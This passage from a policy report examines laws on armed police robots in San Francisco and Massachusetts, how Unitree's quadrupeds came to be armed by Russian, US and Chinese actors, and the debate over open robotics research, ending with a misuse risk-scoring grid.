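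Opponents doubted that the police would use the robots only in extreme cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned of "mission creep", in which the police acquire equipment for emergencies and gradually use it for ordinary work. It cited the Predator, a military drone that had flown over protests. An opponent quoted in San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) argued that the city should reduce police violence instead of giving officers "new tools to kill people".

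After a week of protests, the supervisors reversed themselves on 6 December, banning lethal use for now and sending the question back to a committee. Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) describes the vote as unanimous, while the Bay View reports it as 8 to 3. Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who changed sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). Symon quotes an opposing complaint that the supervisors did not care about officers' lives.

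Six years after Dallas, the ACLU of Florida described it as the only time a robot had been used for deadly force in the United States. Both sides could cite that record, which suggests that a ban would rarely deprive the police of anything they need, but also that they had shown restraint without one. The companies' letter would not have settled the question, because San Francisco's robots were arguably among the "existing technologies" that the signatories had declined to criticise.

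### What Massachusetts police could do

H.5444 is much closer to San Francisco's second vote than to its first. It lets police have or use a robot with a weapon or a disrupter, a device that breaks up a suspected bomb, for two operational purposes: disposing of explosives, and destroying property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officers could use the robot to blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the exemption does not let them use it to kill the hostage-taker.

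Summaries of the bill can obscure this limit. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the exemption as covering "emergency situations involving imminent threats", and Young's news report uses similar words. Under the bill's text, the threat has to justify destroying property. The exemption would not cover a repeat of Dallas, though officers on trial might still plead that they had acted in defence of others.

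The bill also contains a drafting mistake. It lets police test equipment and train officers for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is itself the testing and training clause. The drafters presumably meant clauses (i) and (ii), which cover bomb disposal and the destruction of property. Read literally, the exemption does not cover practice for bomb disposal, the least controversial police use. The 2025 draft had the same error. A court would probably read the clause sensibly, but a criminal law should not depend on courts to correct its wording.

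The warrant rule became narrower as the bill advanced. The 2025 draft required police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property, or using it for surveillance or tracking, if an officer would need one to do the same. H.5444 limits the requirement to robots with a weapon or a disrupter. Day told the House that police would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere they would need one to enter themselves, but under the bill this is true only of those robots. The bill would not add to the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches by an unarmed robot with a camera.

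The reporting rule changed in the same way. Police must record each use of a robot with a weapon or disrupter, including the time, target, purpose and any warrant, and send these records every quarter to the state's public safety office, which publishes the reports once a year. The 2025 draft would have required police to report every use of any robot, including the ordinary surveillance that worries civil liberties groups most. Armed robots are rare in policing, but many forces already use an unarmed Spot.

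### One robot, three owners

Suppose H.5444 is in force, and a hobbyist, a police bomb squad and a defence contractor in Massachusetts each buy the same model of four-legged robot.

A hobbyist who bolts a pistol with a remote trigger to a robot's back and films it shooting at cans has knowingly modified, possessed and operated an armed robot. He faces at least 18 months in custody, even if he owns the pistol lawfully and nobody was in danger. He could have asked the attorney general for an entertainment waiver beforehand. The shop that sold him the robot did not violate the ban, because the robot was unarmed when sold. If he had mounted a paintball gun instead, a court would have to decide whether its makers designed it to injure people or only to mark them.

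If a bomb squad mounts a disrupter on a robot and sends it to a suspicious package in a flat, the bill's exemption for explosives covers the use. The squad needs a warrant if its officers would have needed one to enter the flat themselves, but not if the danger is urgent enough for them to go in without one. Either way, the use goes into the next quarterly report. If a gunman then appears in the hallway, the exemption does not allow the squad to use the disrupter on him.

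The defence contractor fits a machine gun to a robot for an Army trial. As long as the robot is within the scope of the company's Pentagon contract, the act does not apply, so the contractor needs no warrant and does not have to file reports with the state. If it then builds a second armed robot with its own money to show to foreign buyers, that robot is outside the contract, and without a waiver the company's staff would be committing the same crime as the hobbyist.

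If all three robots were Spots, Boston Dynamics' contract would forbid the contractor from arming its robot with a machine gun, even where the state allowed it. The contract is therefore not redundant under the bill, which adds criminal penalties for civilians but leaves the arming of robots for the Pentagon to the manufacturer's own policy.

### Other states, and the bill's position in late 2026

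California came closest to an earlier law. Both chambers of its legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a bill on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Mintz reports that Newsom thought it restricted police too much, because they might have beneficial uses for robots, including using force in some circumstances. He thus objected to the kind of limit that San Francisco had adopted.

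Proposals elsewhere also differ on whether to restrict police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill aimed at civilians and a Montana proposal that would also have barred local police from arming robots. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called the New York bill an "important step" but wanted more action against police surveillance by robots. In March 2021, after the controversy over New York City's use of Spot, city council members had proposed a ban on armed police robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended that proposal as a model.

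The Massachusetts bill, H.5444, has met little open opposition. The House passed it 155 to 1, and John Gaskey, who cast the only vote against it, did not speak about it in the debate. The bill then went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee, where LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it as pending at the end of August.

On 23 July 2026 the Senate approved the ban by another route, as Amendment 118 to a large economic development bill, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The same bill would authorise $25 million for robotics research and $100 million for the state's defence sector, so its supporters evidently saw no conflict between banning armed robots in civilian life and attracting military contractors. The Senate had added a similar ban to an economic bill in 2024, according to *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate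 Tech, A.I.*, from Senator Michael Moore's office, but supporters had to file the proposal again in January 2025.

In August 2026 a committee from both chambers was negotiating the final economic development bill (Perkins, *Massachusetts House and Senate move toward housing goals*, 2026). The formal session ended on 31 July, but new rules allow legislators to pass bills from such committees later (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). Any bill that does not reach the governor by 5 January 2027 will expire. In November, 13 bills were outstanding, and the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect the legislature to finish them all (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). Legislators were still unsure on 3 December (Lisinski, *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*, 2026).

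The robot ban could therefore fail without anyone voting against it if the negotiators drop the amendment or cannot agree on the housing and business measures around it. Its supporters would have to start again in the new session. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, for EFF, that Americans had no laws protecting them from armed police robots and drones, four years after San Francisco's votes.

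## A signatory whose robots were armed by others: Unitree

Unitree, the one Chinese company among the six that signed the 2022 letter, says it makes robots for civilians. Since 2022, the US Marines, the Chinese army and people in Russia have shown its quadrupeds carrying weapons. No published evidence shows Unitree mounting a weapon itself. The dispute is over what the company could have known about its buyers and whether it could have stopped them.

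Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, when he was 26, after quitting the drone maker DJI during his probation. By 2023 the company had more than 60% of the world market for quadrupeds by units sold, according to *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026). Its low prices explain much of that share. According to the investigative firm Kharon, Unitree's cheapest quadrupeds cost under $3,000, compared with $75,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot.

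### The record from 2022 to 2025

The table lists the main cases, along with one purchase for unarmed research that is easy to confuse with them.

| Date | Event | Robot | Who armed it | Evidence for the robot's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Video of a robot with a submachine gun | Apparently a Unitree | Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born inventor | Appearance |
| 15 August 2022 | Rocket launcher shown at an arms fair near Moscow | Go1 | Intellect Machines, a Russian company | Shape of the head, cameras and frame |
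| 9 September 2023 | Live firing of a rocket launcher in California | Go1 | US Marines and the Office of Naval Research | A Marine spokesman confirmed the maker |
| 12 September 2023 | US Army waiver to buy two robots | Go1 EDU | Nobody | Official record |
| May 2024 | Exercise with Cambodia | Probably a B1 | Unknown; Chinese soldiers used it | Brand name visible in state television footage |
| April 2025 | Chinese army video | Go2 | Unknown; Chinese soldiers appear with it | Logo in a close-up |
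| July 2025 (date of the post) | Drill at a college in Chongqing | Two Unitree quadrupeds, model not given | Apparently students, staff and a military training team | The college's own post |

The first two cases came before Unitree signed the letter in October 2022, so the company already knew that people were arming its robots when it made its promise.

### Russia's disguised Go1

Intellect Machines called its exhibit the M-81 and said it could aim, shoot and carry weapons. A black cloth suit covered everything except the robot's cameras. The Insider's *Chinese home bot passed off as combat robodog at Russia's Army 2022* (2022) still identified it as a Go1 by its octagonal head and front cameras, and found that the exhibitor had registered as a company only that April, at an apartment building in St Petersburg. The developers did not comment on the likeness, according to The Moscow Times'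 *Russian RPG-Armed Robot Dog Revealed to Be Chinese Home Bot* (2022). Their spokesperson attributed the robot's shape to "bionics", meaning design that copies animals. A Russian technology site reported that the M-81 used Chinese technology and cost a million roubles, or $16,500. That is about six times the price of a basic Go1.

It is fairly certain that the robot was a Go1, but not that it could have fired the launcher. According to The Insider, the Go1 can carry at most 3 kg and the launcher weighs 4.7 kg with its grenade, so the tube on display may have been empty. The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) doubted that the robot could aim remotely or withstand the shock of firing. The Go1's Russian importer advised customers to walk it only "in sunny weather".

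Video bloggers had already discovered some of these limits when they built mounts and remote triggers for a Go1. The robot could fall over from recoil, or from the weight of a gun alone.

### The American launcher test and the Army's purchases

On 9 September 2023, US Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, put an M72 anti-tank launcher on what they called a "robotic goat" and fired it with a remote trigger, according to the Marine Corps' own account, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (Bray, 2023). The officer in charge explained that a Marine could stay behind cover while the weapon moved closer to its target.

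The test was modest. According to The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher*, the robot stood still between sandbags and carried a training version of the launcher, which fires a 21 mm rocket. In Marine Corps Times' *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023), a spokesman confirmed that Unitree had made the robot and said the real subject of the test was the trigger. A Marine in the official video says the robot is a test platform that the Corps would not issue to its troops. Amazon was selling the same model for $4,899. Kharon dates the test to November 2023, but the Marine Corps' own date is more reliable.

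Three days after the test, the US Army approved an exception to the rules that favour American-made goods so that it could buy two Unitree robots. Martina identifies them as Go2s and places the Marines' test later in the month, but the official record, the U.S. Army's *Two (2) Unitree Robotics Go1 EDU Quadrupedal Robots* (2023), is dated 12 September and lists the older Go1. The Army wanted to test how well legged robots walk through sand, water, tall grass and mud, and it found that American firms did not make enough suitable quadrupeds of satisfactory quality. Martina could not establish whether the Army bought the robots.

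The Army approved at least two more exceptions in 2024. U.S. Army's *One (1) Unitree Robotics Go2 EDU* (2024) gives the same reasons as the first. U.S. Army's *Unitree Go2 EDU with accessories* (2024) concerns a robot for the Army Research Laboratory, which was studying how people can train robots by giving them feedback. The laboratory wrote that it had found no other robot with the movement and voice recognition it needed. All three documents describe unarmed research. They are a useful comparison for the Chinese purchases described below because they show that a military laboratory can want a Unitree for fairly ordinary robotics.

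### Exercises and films by the Chinese army

China's army first displayed its armed robot dogs in Cambodia on 16 May 2024, at the opening of a joint exercise called Golden Dragon (Se, 2024, *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills*). State television then broadcast a two-minute film of the exercise, in which a soldier named Chen Wei says that the robot can take over reconnaissance from human soldiers in a city and strike the enemy (Lendon and Gan, 2024, *China’s military shows off rifle-toting robot dogs*). AOL's *Meet the Chinese army’s latest weapon* notes that Unitree's name was clearly visible on the robot, and describes it as an apparently off-the-shelf product with an ordinary rifle bolted on top.

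Sources disagree about the armed robot's model. Kharon calls it a B1, while Futurism calls it a Go2 that runs for two to four hours. Majumdar reports in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* that the army brought two robots, which may explain the disagreement. One weighed about 15 kg, ran for two to four hours and sent back pictures. The other weighed about 50 kg and could also strike targets. A Go2 weighs about 15 kg, so Futurism probably mistook the lighter robot for the armed one. Martina also identifies the robot that fired a rifle on Chinese state television as a modified B1.

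The smaller robot could plan a route and avoid obstacles by itself, but soldiers controlled it remotely during the exercise. Nothing in these reports shows either robot choosing a target and firing without a person.

The army's April 2025 film was titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". According to Kharon, it shows a quadruped running beside soldiers with an automatic rifle on its back and hitting a target, followed by a close-up of the Go2 logo. YingYu Lin, who studies the Chinese military at Tamkang University in Taiwan, took the film as a sign of "mutual understanding" between the army and the company. That is possible, but the film-makers may simply have left the logo uncovered. The film is reasonable evidence that the army had a Go2, but because it is propaganda, it doesn't reliably show how well the robot shoots.

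Of the Chinese cases, the Chongqing drill is the one where responsibility is clearest. On 2 July 2025, Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering, founded jointly by Huawei and the local government, posted pictures of an exercise with two armed Unitree robots. One carried a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across an athletics field and set a target alight. State media credited the demonstration to students, teachers and a military training team. The drill may have taken place before 2 July, though it is often given that date.

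Chinese army units that face India have also used armed and unarmed quadrupeds. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists nine events between September 2024 and April 2026, including a resupply drill in Xinjiang, scouting at 5,300 metres and a February 2026 drill in which robot dogs carried assault rifles. Younten does not name the maker of the rifle-carrying robots. In a March 2025 drill, Unitree Go2s carried loads and scouted, while another robot, the Robot Wolf, carried the weapons. Some of the identifications are uncertain. For a resupply exercise in January 2025, Younten's table names the Go2, but his text describes B1-class robots carrying 25 to 40 kg.

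Younten concludes that these robots are now standing doctrine in all the major ground formations facing India. But he cites only one to three events for each formation, all from Chinese state media or army accounts that, as he acknowledges, nobody can independently verify. He also cites research that found many Chinese units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems. A drill shows that a unit has tried a robot, but not that the unit would use one in war.

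### Fabricated videos and other companies' robots

Some widely shared videos of armed Unitree robots are fake. In February 2026, *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, examined two videos that appeared to show the company's G1 humanoids at shooting practice. One post of the first video had more than 1.5 million views. In that video, a magazine vanishes from a rifle two seconds after a robot loads it, and another robot passes through a stack of sandbags. Someone had added an imitation state television logo to the second video. Both came from a user of the Chinese platform Bilibili who had labelled them as AI-generated, but the label disappeared when others reposted them. Steinwehr adds that real tests of armed humanoids could still be under way.

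The Robot Wolf, a larger armed quadruped that Chinese soldiers have used in urban combat drills, is another source of confusion. Its maker is Wuba Intelligent Technology, a subsidiary within a state-owned defence group, not Unitree, according to an April 2026 article by Kharon. Reports in March 2026 said that the robot could identify and aim at targets by itself, leaving the decision to fire to a person.

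American legislators have nevertheless tied the Robot Wolf to Unitree. In a letter of 6 May 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote that the wolf's resemblance to Unitree's B2 had "fueled speculation of technology sharing". It added that Unitree had signed a partnership with one of the wolf's developers, citing a Chinese social media post and an article whose headline describes the cooperation as speculation.

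The later link Kharon reports is better documented but indirect. In March 2026 Unitree released a firefighting robot with Baweitong, which had signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba the month before. Having a partner in common does not necessarily mean that Unitree and Wuba share technology, and Kharon does not report that the wolf contains any Unitree parts.

Ukrainian infantry near Toretsk have tried out a small four-legged scouting robot. According to Janes, it distinctly resembles a Go2, but the soldiers did not name the model.

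### Unitree's replies, 2022 to 2026

Unitree's position has barely changed in four years. In late July 2022, after the video of the robot with the submachine gun, it tweeted that it opposed "any form of refit" that could harm people and that it sold only civilian products, according to Packet Storm's *Russian military uses Chinese drones and bots in combat, over manufacturers' protests* (2022). In August, after the Moscow arms fair, its co-founder Chen Li said the company did not support any military applications, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report showing a* (2022). Unitree blamed resellers and said it could not trace where the Go1 had come from.

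After the Cambodian exercise, the company denied supplying the Chinese army, ThePrint (2024) reported, citing the Financial Times. It did not answer Kharon's questions in July 2025 about the army's exercises and its sales to universities. The following month it said in a statement quoted by Sun that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Unitree (2026) repeated the phrase "civilian robotics company" in a January press release about its sales. It did not answer questions from Deutsche Welle in February or Reuters in August.

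The August 2025 statement fits the known facts, since a Russian exhibitor, the US Marines, and the teachers and students in Chongqing are all third parties. But Unitree's critics mostly accuse it of selling to buyers who were likely to arm its robots or pass them to the army. In signing the 2022 letter, Unitree promised to review its customers' intended uses "when possible", and none of these replies describes such a review or mentions a customer it turned away. "Always" is also a little strong. Martina found that Wang's 2016 master's thesis listed defence among the possible future uses of his work, although a student's list of applications is weak evidence of what his company later did.

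There is also some reason to doubt the claim that Unitree could not trace its robots. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service that connected it to a server without the owner's knowledge. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the researchers identified 1,900 connected robots. If Unitree could use that service, it might have been able to find some armed robots, at least while they were online. But using a hidden connection to police customers would itself have been objectionable, and an army can keep a robot off the internet.

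Silence from Unitree is particularly hard to interpret because Chinese law may require it, whether or not the company has anything to hide. In March 2025 China introduced rules restricting what people may publish about its armed forces. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, told Kharon that Unitree could not disclose details of the army's use of its robots without breaking the law, even if it knew them.

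### Kharon's study of procurement records

Neither Unitree nor the army would explain how soldiers got the robots, so Kharon looked at who had bought them. Chinese public institutions publish notices of many of their purchases, and Kharon examined procurement data from 2018 to May 2025. At least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. Two of these, Harbin Institute of Technology and Nanjing University of Aeronautics, are among the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that train many of the people who work in China's defence industry.

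Kharon cites a Chinese news report that nearly 30 institutions had bought Unitree products over five years. The two counts cover different periods, but licensed defence universities are clearly a substantial minority of the academic customers. Sun found in Unitree's share prospectus that research and education provided 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

North University of China, which has a long history of weapons research, stated in documents from December 2022 that its Unitree purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree had promised two months earlier to review its customers' plans. The university had put the purpose in a published notice, so Unitree could have reviewed it.

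The House Select Committee on the CCP cites the same notice and translates its title as "Ordnance Science and Technology - First-Class Discipline Construction Project", so "weapon science and technology" appears to be the name of an academic discipline that the university was building up. On that reading, a weapons department bought a robot, which is still a serious matter for a company that had promised to avoid weaponisation. But we can't tell from the phrase whether the department put a gun on the robot, studied how it walked or used it for teaching.

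Records like these can show that an institution bought a product on a certain date for a stated purpose, but not what happened to the robot after delivery. Kharon did not trace any of the armed robots in the army's films to a university. A licence for classified work also covers a whole institution, and most of its departments may have nothing to do with weapons. Tongji University, which has bid for army contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products in March 2025, including ten humanoids, and said they were for research and student training. That may well be true, and the US Army gave similar reasons for its own Unitree purchases.

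Some notices are also weaker evidence than their summaries suggest. The committee's letter lists Beihang University as a buyer of Unitree robots, but the title of the notice it cites refers to a force-feedback glove. The robots may have been part of the same order.

Kharon's data show no direct sale to an army, but that does not prove there was none, because an army would not announce a secret purchase in a public notice. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, told Kharon that a robot sold for "biomechanics research" could end up in a surveillance or targeting system. The records make this plausible but do not show that it has happened.

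### Military-civil fusion

Chinese universities with both civilian laboratories and weapons licences are part of a deliberate policy called military-civil fusion. Under it, the state tries to make civilian technology, talent and money available to the armed forces, and to bring civilian institutions into defence work. In 2017 the government directed universities to take a larger part in defence research and weapons development, and by then more than 150 of them had credentials for classified weapons work, according to Sun.

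Sun, a China policy analyst at Yale, believes that Unitree "isn't really lying" when it calls itself civilian. In his account the company did not go looking for the army, and nobody needed to order it to serve the army or give it a secret contract. Ordinary incentives did the work, in roughly this order:

- The industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", a status that gives promising firms lower taxes, cheaper finance and access to public procurement.
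- Hangzhou made it one of the city's "six little dragons" and set aside part of its industrial budget for such firms.
- Universities bought its robots, and some of those universities also worked on weapons.
- In November 2025 the ministry appointed Wang as a vice chair of a national committee on standards for humanoid robots. Its members include an institute of a state defence group and several defence universities.

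Unitree accepted tax relief, sold to buyers who came through legitimate channels and took a seat on a committee in its own field, as almost any company would have done. Sun argues that these steps together make military use of a successful Chinese robot maker's products likely, whatever its founder has signed. He concludes that Washington achieves little by blacklisting such firms one at a time, as the Pentagon did with Unitree in 2026, because the system will produce others. He would rather see the United States and its allies build up their own manufacturing.

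This account explains how a company can sincerely oppose weapons and still have its robots appear in an army's propaganda film, which a simple charge of hypocrisy does not explain. It also identifies state funding as a real source of pressure. Kharon reports that emergency state funding saved Unitree from possible collapse in 2017, and that state-backed funds invested in it again in June 2025. A founder with those backers would find it hard to refuse a defence university publicly.

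Sun is less convincing on how much difference the incentives made. In the first nine months of 2025, Unitree received 75.9 million yuan in tax benefits, under 7% of its revenue of 1.15 billion yuan. Many governments give tax relief to technology companies whose products don't appear in army exercises. Sun also notes that the 364-page prospectus never mentions the military, and writes that "the absence is itself the evidence". But a company with no military business would leave it out too, so the omission is not evidence either way.

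His contrast with the United States is also too sharp. He describes the American government as becoming a customer once a firm has matured, but the US military helped pay for Boston Dynamics' early robots and for much of the doctoral work behind Ghost Robotics. The two countries differ more clearly in how openly a company can refuse its government. Boston Dynamics can publish a contract that forbids its own government to arm Spot, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the Chinese army.

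### Would cheap robots be armed anyway?

Military-civil fusion cannot explain how the Marines came to mount a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot. The US armed forces had no special channel to Unitree and did not need one, because anybody with a few thousand dollars could buy the robot. The same is true of the Russian exhibitor and the video bloggers. The House Select Committee on the CCP even lists the company behind the Thermonator, a quadruped with a flamethrower, among American resellers of Unitree robots. On this view, the maker's intentions hardly matter, because someone will arm a capable robot once it is cheap and available through resellers.

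DJI's experience supports this. In April 2022 the drone maker went further than Unitree has in any of its reported statements, promising to end its business with any distributor that sold its products for military use and suspending its operations in Russia and Ukraine. Four months later the Russian embassy in Beijing quoted a general who called DJI's Mavic drone a "symbol of modern warfare". DJI could stop its own sales, but it could not recall drones already on the market or prevent a trader in another country from buying more.

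Still, the counter-case only covers a buyer who gets one robot from a website and hides the purpose, not North University of China, which stated its purpose in a public notice. Unitree could decline such customers, or require its dealers to do so, without controlling every resale. It might lose some academic business and perhaps some official goodwill.

Every armed Unitree in the record above appeared in a display, a test, an exercise or a film, usually alone or in a pair. Analysts told Kharon that such robots probably have limited use in battle for now, and a Go1 that can carry 3 kg in dry weather is a poor weapon. An army that wanted hundreds of armed quadrupeds would need tougher machines, spare parts, software changes and years of support, which are hard to get by buying anonymously on Amazon. A manufacturer can refuse to provide these, but the Chinese army can get them from the state-owned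 group that builds the Robot Wolf.

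## From a published design to a mass-produced robot: Mini Cheetah and the debate on openness

Unitree's quadrupeds owe much of their design to American university research, some of it funded by the US military. Martina (2026) reports this in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, drawing on interviews with a former defence technology official and three of the researchers. The universities had published their results for anyone to use, so Unitree did nothing underhanded. But some of the resulting robots later carried weapons for US Marines, a Russian exhibitor and Chinese soldiers. The history is therefore a useful test of proposals to restrict what roboticists publish.

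### An Army alliance and a leg without gears

The Army Research Laboratory's Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance ran from 2010 to 2020 and brought companies and universities together to work on uncrewed ground vehicles. It started with $63.2 million and a five-year plan, according to The Robot Report. General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank, led the consortium, according to JPL's *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA)*. Boston Dynamics left after Google bought it. MIT was not among the eight partners named in the U.S. Army's 2014 article *Army robotics researchers look far into the future*, but the Army's *Army advances robotics research* lists it as a member at the end of the program.

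One of the partners, the University of Pennsylvania, built a quadruped called Minitaur. *Design Principles for a Family of Direct-Drive Legged Robots* (Kenneally, De and Koditschek, 2016) credits the alliance with supporting the work. Legged robots typically had gears that reduced the motor's speed by a factor of 20 to 300. Minitaur had none, so each motor turned its part of the leg directly. Leaving out the gears helped because they could break in a hard landing and their friction made it hard to sense the ground through the motors.

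But a motor without gears has to push hard while barely turning, which wastes much of its power as heat. Motors made up about 40% of Minitaur's weight, compared with 10 to 15% in more conventional robots. Kenneally and colleagues calculated that with most of the motors they compared, a gearless robot would have had legs too "stubby" to be useful. They needed an unusually strong motor and found one on the open market.

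Kenneally and De took this line of work into Ghost Robotics. At MIT, Sangbae Kim's laboratory had already used DARPA money to develop a different solution. Its Cheetah robots had custom-made motors with light gearing. They ran fast but were expensive, and they were powerful enough to injure the people testing them.

### Why a $300 motor unit was enough

Ben Katz, a student in Kim's laboratory, wanted a cheaper and safer robot. In his bachelor's thesis, *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots* (Katz, 2016), he pointed out that the market for hobby drones had produced strong, very cheap motors that roboticists had mostly neglected. *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018) described an actuator (a self-contained unit that moves one joint) built around such a motor.

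The motor cost $60 to $90, less than a third of the price of the nearly identical one in Minitaur. Katz fitted a small gearbox into the motor's hollow centre and added a circuit board to control the current and measure its position. The parts for each actuator cost about $300. Twelve of these actuators drove a 9 kg quadruped, later named Mini Cheetah, and the hardware for the whole robot cost less than a single actuator from the larger Cheetah.

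The important choice was the gear ratio of 6:1. A gearbox multiplies a motor's torque (turning force) by the gear ratio, but it multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of that ratio. A 6:1 ratio gives the leg six times the torque and 36 times the inertia, while 100:1 would give it 100 times the torque but 10,000 times the inertia. When a foot hits the ground, the impact has to change the motor's speed, which puts a heavy load on the gear teeth if the gearing is high.

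Light gearing also lets the controller set the force on the leg by setting the motor's current. Katz told MIT News, in *Mini cheetah is the first four-legged robot to do a backflip*, that each foot touches the ground for only about 150 milliseconds while the robot runs. In that time the controller has to increase the force, adjust it for balance and reduce it again.

Katz saved more money by giving up precision that legs don't need. His stock gears leave about a quarter of a degree of play at the joint. That would matter in a robot that assembles electronics, but he reasoned that a walking robot rarely needs to place its foot more precisely than within a centimetre. One high-grade bearing would have raised the cost of parts by more than half, so he used several bearings that cost a few dollars each.

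Martina describes Mini Cheetah as building on Pennsylvania's features. Katz's thesis suggests that he drew more on MIT's own Cheetah, from which he took the combination of a strong motor and light gearing. The connection to the Army is clearer for Minitaur than for Katz's actuator. Minitaur's designers name the alliance as a funder, while Katz thanks colleagues and friends in his acknowledgements but mentions no funder there.

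### From the thesis to the Go series

The thesis was close to a set of instructions. Katz gave part numbers and suppliers, explained how to avoid a machining fault that had spoiled some early units, and linked to the circuit designs and control software. He wrote that "very little is novel" in the underlying ideas and hoped his work would help others adopt them. He had decided not to manufacture the actuator himself because he thought there would be no market. Within six months of publishing the thesis, he found Chinese companies selling copies of the actuator on AliExpress.

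Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited both MIT's work on the earlier Cheetahs and Kenneally's paper in his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University, and called the MIT laboratory's contributions "pioneering". He therefore knew the general approach two years before Katz published the cheap version.

Unitree's later Go series resembles Mini Cheetah much more closely. Katz told Martina that the dimensions were almost identical "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, said that Unitree had copied the robot's shape, structure and design. Unitree says on its website that it independently developed its motors, gear reducers and controllers. Both accounts could be true, since a company can develop its own parts for a layout it took from someone else.

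Ramos also credited Unitree with "proper engineering" and said that turning the design into a mass-produced robot was "all on them". It takes a lot of work to turn a laboratory robot that students repair between experiments into a product that thousands of people can use. Unitree launched the Go2 in 2023 at $1,600, about a hundredth of the price of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, though the Vision 60 is much tougher.

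None of the American robotics researchers who spoke to Martina wanted such work kept secret, and the Army Research Laboratory also defended publication. The researchers were more concerned that American companies had failed to manufacture what American universities had invented. Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the project at the Army laboratory, said that it had kick-started the US quadruped industry, but that there was no support for large-scale production and Unitree "just kind of consumed that space". Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said the country still needed to secure capital, skilled workers and parts suppliers, among other things.

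Katz saw a benefit in the copying because cheap actuators from China had helped the whole field advance. MIT also kept publishing, and the thesis *Design of a high torque density modular actuator for dynamic robots* followed Katz's.

Academics build their careers on publication, so their opposition to secrecy is unsurprising. It still deserves some weight, because a competitor had copied these academics' own designs. But they were mainly discussing who profits from open research, which is a separate question from who it might hurt.

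### How openness makes weapons easier to build

Righetti and Boulanin regard open publication, software and hardware as central to robotics, and Righetti has contributed to this openness himself. Frey and colleagues list Katz's thesis and an open legged-robot design co-authored by Righetti among the releases that made such robots more available. But Righetti and Boulanin worry that the same openness saves work for armies, militias and terrorists.

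Their main examples are software. ROS, the free Robot Operating System, was intended for civilian use but now has a military version, ROS-M, for developing autonomous systems. Betaflight is open-source software that stabilises and steers small drones, and Ukrainian manufacturers use it widely in drones that explode on their targets. The Islamic State has used commercial drones with open-source control software for almost a decade.

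These cases differ morally. Many people who would be horrified to have helped the Islamic State would be glad to have helped Ukraine. But a developer who puts a program online for everyone cannot choose which of them uses it.

Righetti and Boulanin argue that more people can exploit robotics research than nuclear or biological research. Only a few well-resourced actors, mostly states, can obtain nuclear or biological weapons, whereas a motivated individual can assemble a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. They expect the problem to grow as developers release general AI models that can control many kinds of robot, because these models reduce the engineering needed to misuse one.

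How likely research is to be misused depends on its subject, its maturity and the form in which it is released. Research on swarming is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robotics, and a tested program is easier to misuse than a theory. Even open code can be hard to reuse without documentation. To judge the possible harm, Righetti and Boulanin propose asking who or what the harm would affect, how widely and for how long, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse or only after further steps.

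### Scoring a theoretical paper and a navigation package

Righetti and Boulanin offer a grid for combining these judgements. The assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each, then multiplies the two scores. Righetti and Boulanin don't work through an example, so the scores below are illustrative.

A paper might prove when a group of robots can stay in formation without a leader. An attacker would have to write the software, adapt it to real robots and test it, so the likelihood of misuse is low (1). The harm might be medium (2), or high (3) if the assessor is thinking of armed swarms. A free package might instead let a commercial quadruped find its way through a building by camera, without a radio link. If it comes with instructions and runs on the day someone downloads it, misuse is likely (3). The possible harm is high (3) because people could use it to direct attacks.

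| Release | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Label in the grid | Label in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical paper, moderate harm | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low | Low |
| Theoretical paper, severe harm | 1 | 3 | 3 | Medium | Low |
| Navigation package for approved users only | 2 | 3 | 6 | High | Medium or high |
| Navigation package, open to all | 3 | 3 | 9 | High | High |

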